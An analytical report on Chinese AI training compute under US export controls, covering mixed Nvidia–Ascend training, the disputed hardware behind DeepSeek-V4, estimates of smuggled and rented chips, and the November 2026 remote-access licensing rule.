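The Ascends then have to do as much work in those five months as the whole GPU cluster does. At Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's ratio of about three 950DTs to one GB300 for serving users, the developer would need about three times as many Ascends as GPUs. Most rollouts also can't start until pre-training has produced a model, so the developer saves the full five months only if it has other projects to run on chips that would otherwise sit idle.

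Some of the 80 units are hard to move to Ascends. Before a large run, developers test new designs by pre-training many small models, which requires backward passes and, on Ascends, often new kernels. Post-training also includes backward passes, though *SLAI T-Rex* suggests that Ascends can handle them. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) probably describes the same project, which used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to the Shenzhen government. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) covers the same claim but notes that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general.

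Stage splitting does not change the final run, which in the example still takes two months on the whole GPU cluster. The developer could use the five months it saved to make the run 3.5 times as large, at 70 units, but the run would then last seven months and its methods might be out of date by the end. For a run of a given length, the number of GPUs still limits model size. If Chinese developers mostly use their Ascends this way, the controls harm their largest training runs more than their experiments or their service to users.

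### Spreading one run over both kinds of chip

Engineers plan a mixed run by timing each kind of chip on a few steps of the real model and measuring the links within and between the two groups of chips. They then divide the work so that both groups finish each step at about the same time, and check that each chip's share fits in its memory.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 GPUs that each deliver 350 trillion useful operations per second (TFLOP/s), about what DeepSeek's H800s managed. It also has 4,000 Ascends that each deliver 230 TFLOP/s, which is 31 per cent of the 910C's peak and a little less than the Shenzhen engineers achieved. In EFLOP/s, or millions of TFLOP/s, the totals before any communication losses are:

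GPUs alone: 2,000 × 350 TFLOP/s = 0.70 EFLOP/s

Both, perfectly balanced: 0.70 + (4,000 × 230 TFLOP/s) = 1.62 EFLOP/s

Both, with equal work for every chip: 6,000 × 230 TFLOP/s = 1.38 EFLOP/s

The equal split loses 15 per cent because every GPU has to wait for the Ascends. In this fleet, an equal split is slower than using the GPUs alone whenever an Ascend is less than a third as fast as a GPU. For example, at the 96 TFLOP/s per Ascend that Huawei reported for *Pangu Ultra MoE*, it would give 0.58 EFLOP/s.

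#### Dividing the work unequally

Engineers can balance the load by dividing the model's layers, the training data or the experts.

If developers divide the layers between the two groups of chips, each token passes through one group's layers and then the other's. In a 61-layer model such as V4-Pro, the GPUs in the example would take 26 layers and the Ascends 35. Because a layer is usually too complicated to split at an arbitrary point, the work can be balanced only approximately, and the balance gets worse when each chip holds just a few layers. A fast chip may also lack the memory for the extra layers it should take. An H800 pre-trains about as fast as four to six 910Bs but has only 1.25 times the memory of a single 910B.

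If the groups divide the data, each holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. The GPUs in the example would process about 41 million of these and the Ascends about 54 million. The groups then add up their corrections, which must count every token equally even though one group processed more. Dividing the data allows a much finer balance of work, but both groups need enough memory for the whole model.

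If developers divide a mixture-of-experts model's experts between Ascend chips and Nvidia GPUs, the faster chips can hold more of them. But a token may need experts on both kinds of chip in every layer. Some experts also receive more tokens as training proceeds, so an initially balanced split may become unbalanced.

The table estimates how much data would pass between the two groups for a model with V4-Pro's published dimensions. The estimates assume that the sequence of layers switches groups only once, that corrections take two bytes per parameter, and that half of all traffic to and from experts crosses between groups. The estimates for layers and experts cover only the forward pass.

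| What engineers divide | What passes between the groups | Traffic per token |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Results of the first group's last layer | about 57 kilobytes |
| Data | Corrections to every parameter, once per step | about 34 kilobytes |
| Experts | Tokens on their way to experts and back, in every layer | about 4 megabytes |

Dividing a model's experts between Ascend chips and Nvidia GPUs requires about 70 times as much traffic between the two groups as dividing its layers, so it is usually better to keep each layer's experts on one kind of chip and divide the layers or the data.

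#### What goes wrong

Even a good plan leaves some chips waiting, because speeds change during a run. A chip may slow down when it gets hot, or an expert may suddenly receive more tokens, and every such delay holds up both groups.

Nvidia GPUs and Ascend chips also exchange data through different libraries, Nvidia's NCCL and Huawei's HCCL, and neither library works with the other company's chips. Engineers need a third library to connect them, or they have to copy the data through the servers' ordinary memory, which is slower.

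Number formats are another problem because the 910B and 910C lack FP8. The simplest solution is to use BF16 on every chip, but then the GPUs lose FP8's savings. If each group of chips uses its own best format instead, the corrections they add together contain different rounding errors.

These differences make faults harder to find. While training V4, DeepSeek saw sudden jumps in the model's error, and they recurred even after it went back to an earlier copy of the model. Like Meituan, it had made its training steps exactly repeatable to help engineers look for the cause. In a mixed run, a step repeats exactly only if each piece of work runs on the same kind of chip as before.

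Finally, the whole run stops when either group fails. If the GPUs work 95 per cent of the time and the Ascends 70 per cent, and their faults are unrelated, a mixed run would make progress about two thirds of the time and average 1.08 EFLOP/s instead of 1.62. The same chips doing separate jobs would average 1.31 EFLOP/s in total. The mixed run would still be much faster than the GPUs alone, which would average 0.67 EFLOP/s. Mixing is therefore worthwhile mainly when a developer urgently wants to finish one large run and is willing to waste some computing power.

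### What researchers have tested

Two research systems support training on mixed chips, but only one of them combined Nvidia and Huawei chips. *HAPMoE* (Fan, Cong et al., 2026), from Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Infinigence AI, describes software that plans how to train mixture-of-experts models on different types of chips. *ETH* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) mainly uses different versions of the Ascend 910B.

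| System | Chips in one run | Largest test | Nvidia with Ascend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAPMoE | H800 and Ascend 910B | 64 chips | Yes |
| HAPMoE | A100 and Ascend 910B | 32 chips | Yes |
| HAPMoE | H800 and AMD MI300X | 128 chips | No |
| ETH | Two of the Ascend 910B2, 910B3 and 910B4 | 1,024 chips | No |
| ETH | A100 and Nvidia RTX 3090 | 64 chips | No |

HAPMoE measures the performance of each kind of chip, then searches for a plan in under a minute. The search includes plans with unequal numbers of layers and favors keeping cooperating experts on the same kind of chip. Its larger test model has about 122 billion parameters, less than a tenth of V4-Pro's total.

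Fan and colleagues report that their planning software averaged 1.67 to 1.78 times the throughput of an existing framework for mixed hardware on mixed clusters of 16 to 32 chips, and reached 3.2 times in the best case. Both ran on the same chips, so these figures do not measure how much the 910Bs added to the H800s.

A more useful test gave every chip the same work instead of dividing it unequally. On a cluster of 16 H800s and 16 910Bs, this cut throughput by 38 per cent, according to the paper's table. But the same table shows each step taking 2.3 times as long, which should mean a fall of about 57 per cent, and the text also suggests larger losses. If waiting for the slower chips explains the whole loss, the 910Bs ran at between 27 and 45 per cent of the H800s' speed. The lower figure is close to the ratio of about four to one that follows from DeepSeek's and Huawei's own reports. At either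 speed, the H800s would have spent at least half their time waiting.

HAPMoE's predictions were also least accurate for this pair of makes. When the researchers planned the 64-chip run from measurements on a smaller cluster, each step took 16 per cent longer than predicted. The errors in the other large tests were about 10 per cent or less. The researchers acknowledge that production clusters could have congestion, failures and other effects they did not test.

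*ETH* makes a good case for dividing data unequally between chips, as well as layers. When Yu and colleagues used older software to train a 175-billion-parameter model on 910B2s and 910B3s, the slowest chip took up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest. The 910B2 is about 1.2 times as fast as the 910B3 but has the same memory, so it could not hold the extra layers needed to balance the work. In a separate test on a 13-billion-parameter model, the researchers reduced the memory available to the faster chips. The ratio of the slowest chip's time to the fastest's then rose from 1.11 to 1.87 when layers were divided unequally, but only from 1.09 to 1.17 when data was divided unequally.

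With both methods, ETH trained up to twice as fast as two earlier systems. After 2,000 steps, its learning curve on a cluster with mixed versions of the 910B differed by about 0.1 per cent from its curve on a cluster with only one version. But these chips are similar and use the same software, so the result does not show that combining Nvidia and Huawei chips would give equally close results. ETH also doesn't yet support dividing experts between chips, which nearly all the leading Chinese models need.

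*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, trained a larger model, Ling-Plus, on several kinds of chip. Ling-Plus is a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of them active. Ant's Ling team estimated that pre-training on a trillion tokens would cost about 5.1 million yuan on lower-specification hardware, about 20 per cent less than the 6.35 million yuan it would cost on high-performance chips.

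The Ling paper identifies its accelerators only by letters. One has the same peak rate and memory as Nvidia's H800. Another closely matches Huawei's Ascend 910B2, with 370 trillion operations per second, 64 gigabytes of memory and no FP8 support. Bloomberg reported at the time that Ant had used chips from Huawei and Alibaba.

Ant apparently moved training between clusters of different chips rather than running one job across all of them at once. This is easier than a mixed run because only a saved copy of the model has to move from one type of chip to another. But engineers still have to keep small differences in arithmetic from adding up after the move. The paper is fairly good evidence that a developer can use whichever cluster is free. The reported saving is in money, though, and training on cheaper chips can still take longer.

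No developer seems to have reported a pre-training run that was frontier-scale, in either sense of "frontier", and used Nvidia GPUs and Ascend chips at the same time. Methods exist for dividing the work between them, but nobody has publicly shown that thousands of chips of both makes can run together for weeks.

### The disputed hardware behind DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and V4-Flash has 13 billion. The usual formula gives their pre-training compute:

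V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion tokens ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Together, they took about 3.7 times as much compute to train as V3. DeepSeek's old cluster of 2,048 H800s would have needed about 200 days to train them at the speed it reached with V3, so the company probably used more chips, better chips or both.

#### What DeepSeek has published

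DeepSeek's report on V3 gave the chip type, cluster size and GPU-hours. The description of V4's training setup in *DeepSeek-V4* omits all three, though it details batch sizes and learning rates.

In the report, DeepSeek says it validated a method for overlapping communication and calculation in mixture-of-experts layers on both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend chips. It reports speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference and up to 1.96 times for work such as rollouts. It also released a version of the method written for Nvidia's CUDA. This shows that DeepSeek had important parts of V4 working on Ascend chips, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek used them for pre-training.

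The number formats suggest that Nvidia chips did most of V4's training. DeepSeek says its post-training reused its existing FP8 training software, and the 910B and 910C have no FP8 circuits. The 950 series does, but it was scarce when V4 came out in April. *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* reports that DeepSeek said V4's throughput would be limited until Ascend 950PR systems shipped at scale in the second half of the year. If DeepSeek had too few 950s to serve V4 at full throughput in April, it probably didn't have thousands of them for pre-training months earlier.

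Other details are compatible with Blackwell but do not require it. During rollouts, V4 does some of its attention calculations entirely in four-bit numbers. Blackwell and the Ascend 950 series have circuits for this. The H800 does not, but software can convert the numbers to eight bits before the H800 processes them. DeepSeek also dropped V3's four-server limit. The limit is less necessary on systems that connect more chips through fast links, though better overlapping could also have made it unnecessary.

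#### Huawei's claim

Hours after the release, Huawei said that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which drew on Reuters. Quartz (2026) reported that outsiders did not know how DeepSeek had divided the training between Huawei and Nvidia chips.

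Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek itself "said it used" Ascend chips to train the model. This claim goes further than Reuters's report and is most likely a loose summary of Huawei's statement.

Some headlines went further than Huawei's claim, which covers only part of the training of the smaller model, Flash. Flash accounts for about 20 per cent of the two models' combined pre-training compute, so even if Ascends did half of its pre-training, that would be a tenth of the total. Huawei may also have meant post-training. In Emirates 24|7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*, He Hui of the consultancy Omdia said V4 showed that top Chinese models "can now run on Chinese hardware". That is well supported, but running a model is much easier than training one.

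#### The Nvidia accounts

Nvidia's chips did the main work, according to several accounts. The Information reported in December 2025, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the smuggling scheme described. A US official told Reuters in February that DeepSeek had trained on Blackwells, presumably referring to V4, which appeared two months later.

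The first technical evidence came in November 2026, when Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that numerical patterns in V4-Flash's published parameters match Blackwell hardware. This does not prove that the model was trained on Blackwells.

According to a news aggregator, DeepSeek replied that V4's hardware was H800s and Ascend 910Cs. The reply is unconfirmed, as no original statement seems to be available. This answer would also cause DeepSeek the least trouble, since it could have bought the H800s legally.

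Huawei's claim and the Blackwell allegation can both be true, even for Flash. DeepSeek could have pre-trained the model on Nvidia chips and then used Ascends for some of the post-training. This is the most likely explanation because it fits the FP8 software, Huawei's limited claim, and DeepSeek's reported failure to train R2 on Ascends the year before. It is less clear which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used. If they were H800s, V4 shows how long old stock can remain useful, whereas if they were Blackwells, it mainly shows that developers can get around the controls.

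### DeepSeek's growing use of Huawei's chips

Press reports before the launch said DeepSeek had spent months rewriting code so that V4 would run on Huawei's chips. Neither company seems to have said how many engineers this took or what other work it delayed. V4 came out 16 months after V3, but that gap could have many causes.

Much of the code written for one make of chip should be reusable on another. For V4, DeepSeek replaced most of the model's hundreds of small operations with kernels written in TileLang, which makes code easier to move between chips. DeepSeek says these kernels remain competitive in speed and can match the results of handwritten CUDA code bit for bit, which helps engineers check a new kernel against one they already trust. They still have to tune the code for each make of chip.

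Huawei said in a livestream that its 950PR and 950DT chips worked with DeepSeek's V4 on the day the model was released, according to Chow and Chen. This is a clear improvement on early 2025, when engineers had to adapt DeepSeek's models to Ascend after release. But it mostly helps with stage splitting, because DeepSeek can start serving users on Ascend chips sooner and keep its Nvidia GPUs for training.

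DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascends. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported the plan in early November 2026, citing several industry sources, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The newspaper added that DeepSeek had so far used Ascends mainly for inference, which also suggests that they played a small part in training V4. The report leaves open whether Ascends would do all of V5's pre-training or just more of the training than before.

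Whether the plan is realistic depends on the size of V5. Liang apparently told investors about roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators. If these are 950DTs and average 113 TFLOP/s each, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's central estimate implies, they could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about 62 days. V4-Pro took nearly three times as much compute as V3. If V5 requires another increase of that size, pre-training it on the same chips would take about six months, so DeepSeek would probably need more Ascends or have to do part of the pre-training on its Nvidia GPUs.

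## How much compute each source supplies

Chinese developers probably have access to the computing power of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s. This is the median estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counted chips from every known source in April 2026 and gave a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Rented chips outside China were the largest source, closely followed by domestic accelerators. A single developer may have very little of the total. DeepSeek's share was about 20,000, if the leaked talk by its founder is accurate.

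### Converting chips to a common unit

Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk divides each chip's peak rate in eight-bit arithmetic by the H100's. TPP gives nearly the same answer:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × TPP per chip ÷ 15,800

An Ascend 910B has about a third of the peak rate of an H100, a 910C three quarters, a 950 half and an H20 15 per cent. An H200 has the same peak rate as an H100, so it counts as one. ChinaTalk counts Nvidia's B200 as about 2.5 H100s.

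The unit ignores utilization, memory and interconnect, so it overstates how useful Ascend chips are for pre-training. It also counts the 910C's eight-bit integer (INT8) performance, which developers rarely use for training. For pre-training, a 910C provides only 0.38 times as much compute as an H100 using FP8, and less than a 950.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main limit on large training runs |
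|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic accelerators | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Lower utilization; different makes are hard to combine |
| Legal purchases from US companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nearly half is H20s |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | Scattered among buyers, without Nvidia's support |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Large-scale access needs a US licence since November 2026 |

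All the figures in the table come from ChinaTalk. A companion article that worked backwards from how much computing China's models need also arrived at about 2.8 million, but the ranges are so wide that the two estimates could easily agree by chance.

Excluding rented chips, ChinaTalk's count is about 9 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, used customs records in *Geopolitics of AI* to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch, so Epoch's estimate is only a partial check on ChinaTalk's.

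### How many Ascend chips Huawei can make

McGuire's median forecast of a million Ascends in 2026 converts as follows:

910C: 500,000 × 12,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 380,000 H100-equivalents

950 series: 500,000 × 8,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 253,000 H100-equivalents

The total for 2026 is about 630,000 H100 equivalents, roughly double the 304,000 implied by his forecast for 2025. If each 910C counts as only 0.38 of an H100, the 2026 total falls to about 440,000.

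The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, according to a piece by David Feith that the Hudson Institute published. A B300 has about the same eight-bit rate as a B200, so this is roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. McGuire's figure is 1.6 to 4 times as high.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. IFP puts the output of all American companies, including Nvidia, at 6.89 million B300s, or about 17 million H100-equivalents. If IFP's figure is right, Epoch's estimate puts Huawei below 690,000 H100-equivalents, which is 4 per cent of the American total.

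Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about Huawei. The consultancy estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. That is faster than Nvidia grew from the same starting point, and Futurum expects Chinese AI chips to overcome their constraints in 2027 or 2028. However, Huawei can grow this fast from a small base and still fall further behind a competitor that adds far more chips each year. Revenue also grows faster than the number of chips sold if Huawei raises its prices, which is likely during a shortage.

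#### Fabrication, memory and packaging

Three steps limit how many Ascends reach customers. The first is making the processors. SMIC cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns in one pass, so it prints each one in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for a fault. Futurum lists both SMIC and Taiwan's TSMC as makers of the 910C's processors, which suggests that some of Huawei's output so far has depended on a foreign factory.

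Memory may now be the tighter limit on Huawei's production. A 910C has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the half a million 910Cs in McGuire's forecast would need four million stacks. Epoch AI calls this memory the key bottleneck and thinks Chinese manufacturers will not expand quickly enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. It estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. But Futurum expects China to master the next generation of high-bandwidth memory that same year, so memory accounts for much of the disagreement about Huawei's future.

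The last step is packaging, in which a factory joins two processors and eight memory stacks into one 910C. A fault at this stage can waste working parts.

US controls also make it harder for Huawei to produce Ascends. The December 2024 rule created or revised 16 categories of control covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and related software, and extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods (Covington, 2024). If Huawei makes fewer Ascends because it cannot buy memory or equipment, that is as much an effect of the controls as developers being unable to buy H100s. Comparing Huawei's output with the GPUs that Chinese developers cannot buy therefore shows how much of the shortage remains, but not how many chips Huawei could have made without the controls.

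#### Other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei accounts for about three quarters of ChinaTalk's domestic total. Most of the rest comes from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, with an estimated 470,000 chips, and from Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin, with between 160,000 and 200,000 each. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's H100, and T-Head's 470,000 provide only about as much compute as 70,000 H100s.

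Because mixing different kinds of chip in one training run is so difficult, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham expect the smaller brands' chips to be used mainly for experiments, fine-tuning and serving users, which leaves large groups of identical Ascends free for pre-training. The size of these groups also depends on data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei Ascend data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

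### How much of this DeepSeek has

According to Huxiu's summary of the unconfirmed transcript, DeepSeek has computing power equivalent to about 20,000 "H" chips, presumably H100s or H800s, an order of magnitude less than the leading American developers have. The article's short description gives 20,000 as the total for all of China, which cannot be right because Nvidia legally sold several times that many H800s there.

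The 16,000 Huawei chips allotted to DeepSeek, identified in the summary as Ascend 950s, are equivalent on paper to about 8,000 H100s. It is unclear whether they are part of the 20,000, or how many had arrived by May. In April DeepSeek was still waiting for Huawei to ship the 950 series in volume.

According to accounts of the talk, Liang also estimated that a model of the size he attributes to the largest American ones would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. This is the least certain of his figures. If it is right, DeepSeek would need the equivalent of 100,000 to 125,000 H100s, five or six times what it apparently has.

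Two hundred thousand 950s would be 40 per cent of the number McGuire expects Huawei to make in 2026. The estimate also assumes that four Ascends can replace one GB300. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think pre-training requires eight to ten, in which case DeepSeek would need 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends, most or all of the output McGuire expects. Tencent and ByteDance also buy from Huawei, and they need chips to serve their users.

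Training a model like Kimi K3 is a smaller and more realistic goal. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 27,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train such a model in 90 days. They think the whole project, including experiments and post-training, would need 50,000 to 100,000 950-class chips for much of a year. The 950s in McGuire's forecast would be enough for five to ten such projects if they were used for nothing else, but in practice they are probably enough for a few.

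### Restricted GPUs already in China

#### Old stock

Before each new restriction took effect, Chinese companies bought whatever Nvidia could still sell them. ChinaTalk estimates they bought about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s (a version of the A100 made for China with slower links between chips) and 116,000 H800s. Together these provide about as much compute as 217,000 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on less than 2 per cent of the H800s, so the country had enough for many runs of that size, although the chips belonged to many companies.

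This stock is also wearing out. The newest of these chips are three years old and the A100s are at least four. ChinaTalk's count includes failed chips. Chinese companies bought far more H20s, about 1.5 million, but the combined peak rate of those chips equals that of only 224,000 H100s.

#### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated a median of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used a similar method to estimate 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025.

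Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The lower end is the best supported, because indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, though not every allegation will prove true.

A single case can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Adding that case raised the median by 72,000.

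CNAS lists several smaller cases. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, and authorities in Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. The first order works out to about $50,000 per H100, including its share of the server.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of smuggled servers, at $50,000 per H100, it would represent about 64,000 H100s. This estimate covers only one route and only the imports that Chinese customs recorded, so the total could be much larger, but these data don't prove that it is.

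Other evidence shows demand better than supply. Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in the country's western deserts, but those plans don't show how many chips were delivered. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases show that buyers can get such chips through ordinary-looking contracts, but 56 chips are far too few to train a large model.

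A few thousand smuggled chips could support a training run like DeepSeek-V3's only if they were in one place, not spread over dozens of buyers. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled clusters, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair them.

#### Licensed H200s

Licensed H200s could have been a larger source than any of these. The nearly 900,000 chips that the Trump administration reportedly approved could have supplied roughly as much compute as all the domestic accelerators in ChinaTalk's count combined. In April 2026, ChinaTalk left them out because the orders seemed to be in "regulatory limbo", and Lutnick told the Senate that none had been delivered.

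Washington's conditions and Beijing's instructions to buy domestic chips probably both contributed to the missing H200s, and it is unclear which mattered more. If Beijing's instructions mattered more, the shortfall reflects Chinese policy as much as American controls.

In November 2026, Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Nvidia made the statement during the eleven days Jensen Huang was out of office after resigning over his relationship with a former executive of the cloud company Megaspeed. Huang has long wanted to sell to China, so his return could change the policy again.

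### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia can use Nvidia's newest products without importing them. ChinaTalk estimates that rental supplies about a million H100-equivalents. This is its least certain figure, because cloud companies don't publish how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. The estimate also includes a multiplier for undiscovered data centres. IFP expected rental to supply 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31 per cent a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's figures imply that the share was already 36 per cent in April.

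IFP places about three quarters of this capacity in South-East Asia. The business is centred in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is one of the main customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed a lot of the new capacity to ByteDance, partly through its own projects and partly through American cloud companies such as Oracle. In ChinaTalk's later count, the cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor is the largest single uncertainty in the rental total.

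The delay in sending data between China and an overseas data centre probably does not prevent large-scale training on rented chips, although ChinaTalk cites it as a reason for doubt. The chips in a training run exchange data mostly with each other, inside the data centre. The developer sends the text in advance and collects the finished model at the end, so a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters. Reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models overseas also suggest that distance did not stop them. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad could be a greater obstacle.

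#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, also rented out computing power on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. An order from a Singapore company for a Malaysian data centre can lead to either rental or smuggling, so officials have to check whether the chips are still there. Analysts also have trouble telling the two apart, and some of Megaspeed's chips could appear in estimates of both.

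Enforcement was also slow in this case. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. The department did not add Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List until 23 November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). American companies now need a licence to sell to them.

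Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that several departments had supported the listing for months but that Commerce "has the pen", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to protect relations with China. If so, the government had the evidence and legal power to act long before it did.

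### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It covers customers with headquarters, or a parent company with headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Four groups now need a licence:

- Suppliers that send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world, knowing that it gives or will give such a customer access to more than 12 million TPP.
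- Data centres that begin offering that much access on chips they already have.
- Data centres that were already doing so before the rule. They have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States.

These requirements can overlap. The fourth allows an American cloud company to ship chips to its own data centre in Johor without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports. But if that data centre rents more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance, it needs a licence under one of the others.

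Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, officials presume that the supplier knew. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company.

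Officials will decide applications for large-scale remote access case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts computing that a company uses only to recommend products or content, which could matter greatly to ByteDance. But Katten found that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exemption, because it states that data centres serving recommendation systems need a licence after 90 days.

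#### Whether rental was legal before

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had previously told companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. A data centre that loses business could use both facts to challenge the rule in court.

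The Bureau's position on past rentals now seems stricter. According to Katten, the Bureau says an existing control already applies when a Chinese company bought the capacity or is its main remote user, accounting for more than half of its use. If that interpretation is right, some arrangements that looked legal may have broken the rules, especially clusters dedicated to one Chinese customer. Nvidia told data-centre operators in November that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. That limit would keep the operators from triggering the existing control.

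#### How the threshold compares with known runs

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, or only about 330 B200s at 36,000 TPP each. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s total 32 million TPP, almost three times the threshold, and the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 total 21 times the threshold.

A developer could still train on a smaller cluster for longer. The table shows how long pre-training would take on 760 H100s or 330 B200s, if each H100 did useful work as fast as one of DeepSeek's H800s and the B200s ran at the same utilization as the H100s.

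| Model | Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | about 14 months |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | about 15 months |
| A model like Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | nearly 3 years |

A developer could therefore repeat V3's pre-training without a licence two years after the original, but could not repeat the pre-training of a leading 2026 Chinese model quickly enough to be useful.

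The threshold restricts other work less. The Shenzhen team that further trained DeepSeek-V4 reportedly used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, whose combined TPP is almost exactly 12 million. A developer might also rent just under the limit from each of several independent providers. This would help little with pre-training, because providers running a single job together would probably count as linked data centres. Separate experiments and rollouts can run in unlinked data centres, so the rule, like stage splitting, constrains the final run most.

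### How Chinese companies have responded

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when the company trains its next models, according to CNA. Reuters reported on 2 December that Moonshot AI had warned that losing overseas computing power could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, according to the same story (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, carried by The Straits Times).

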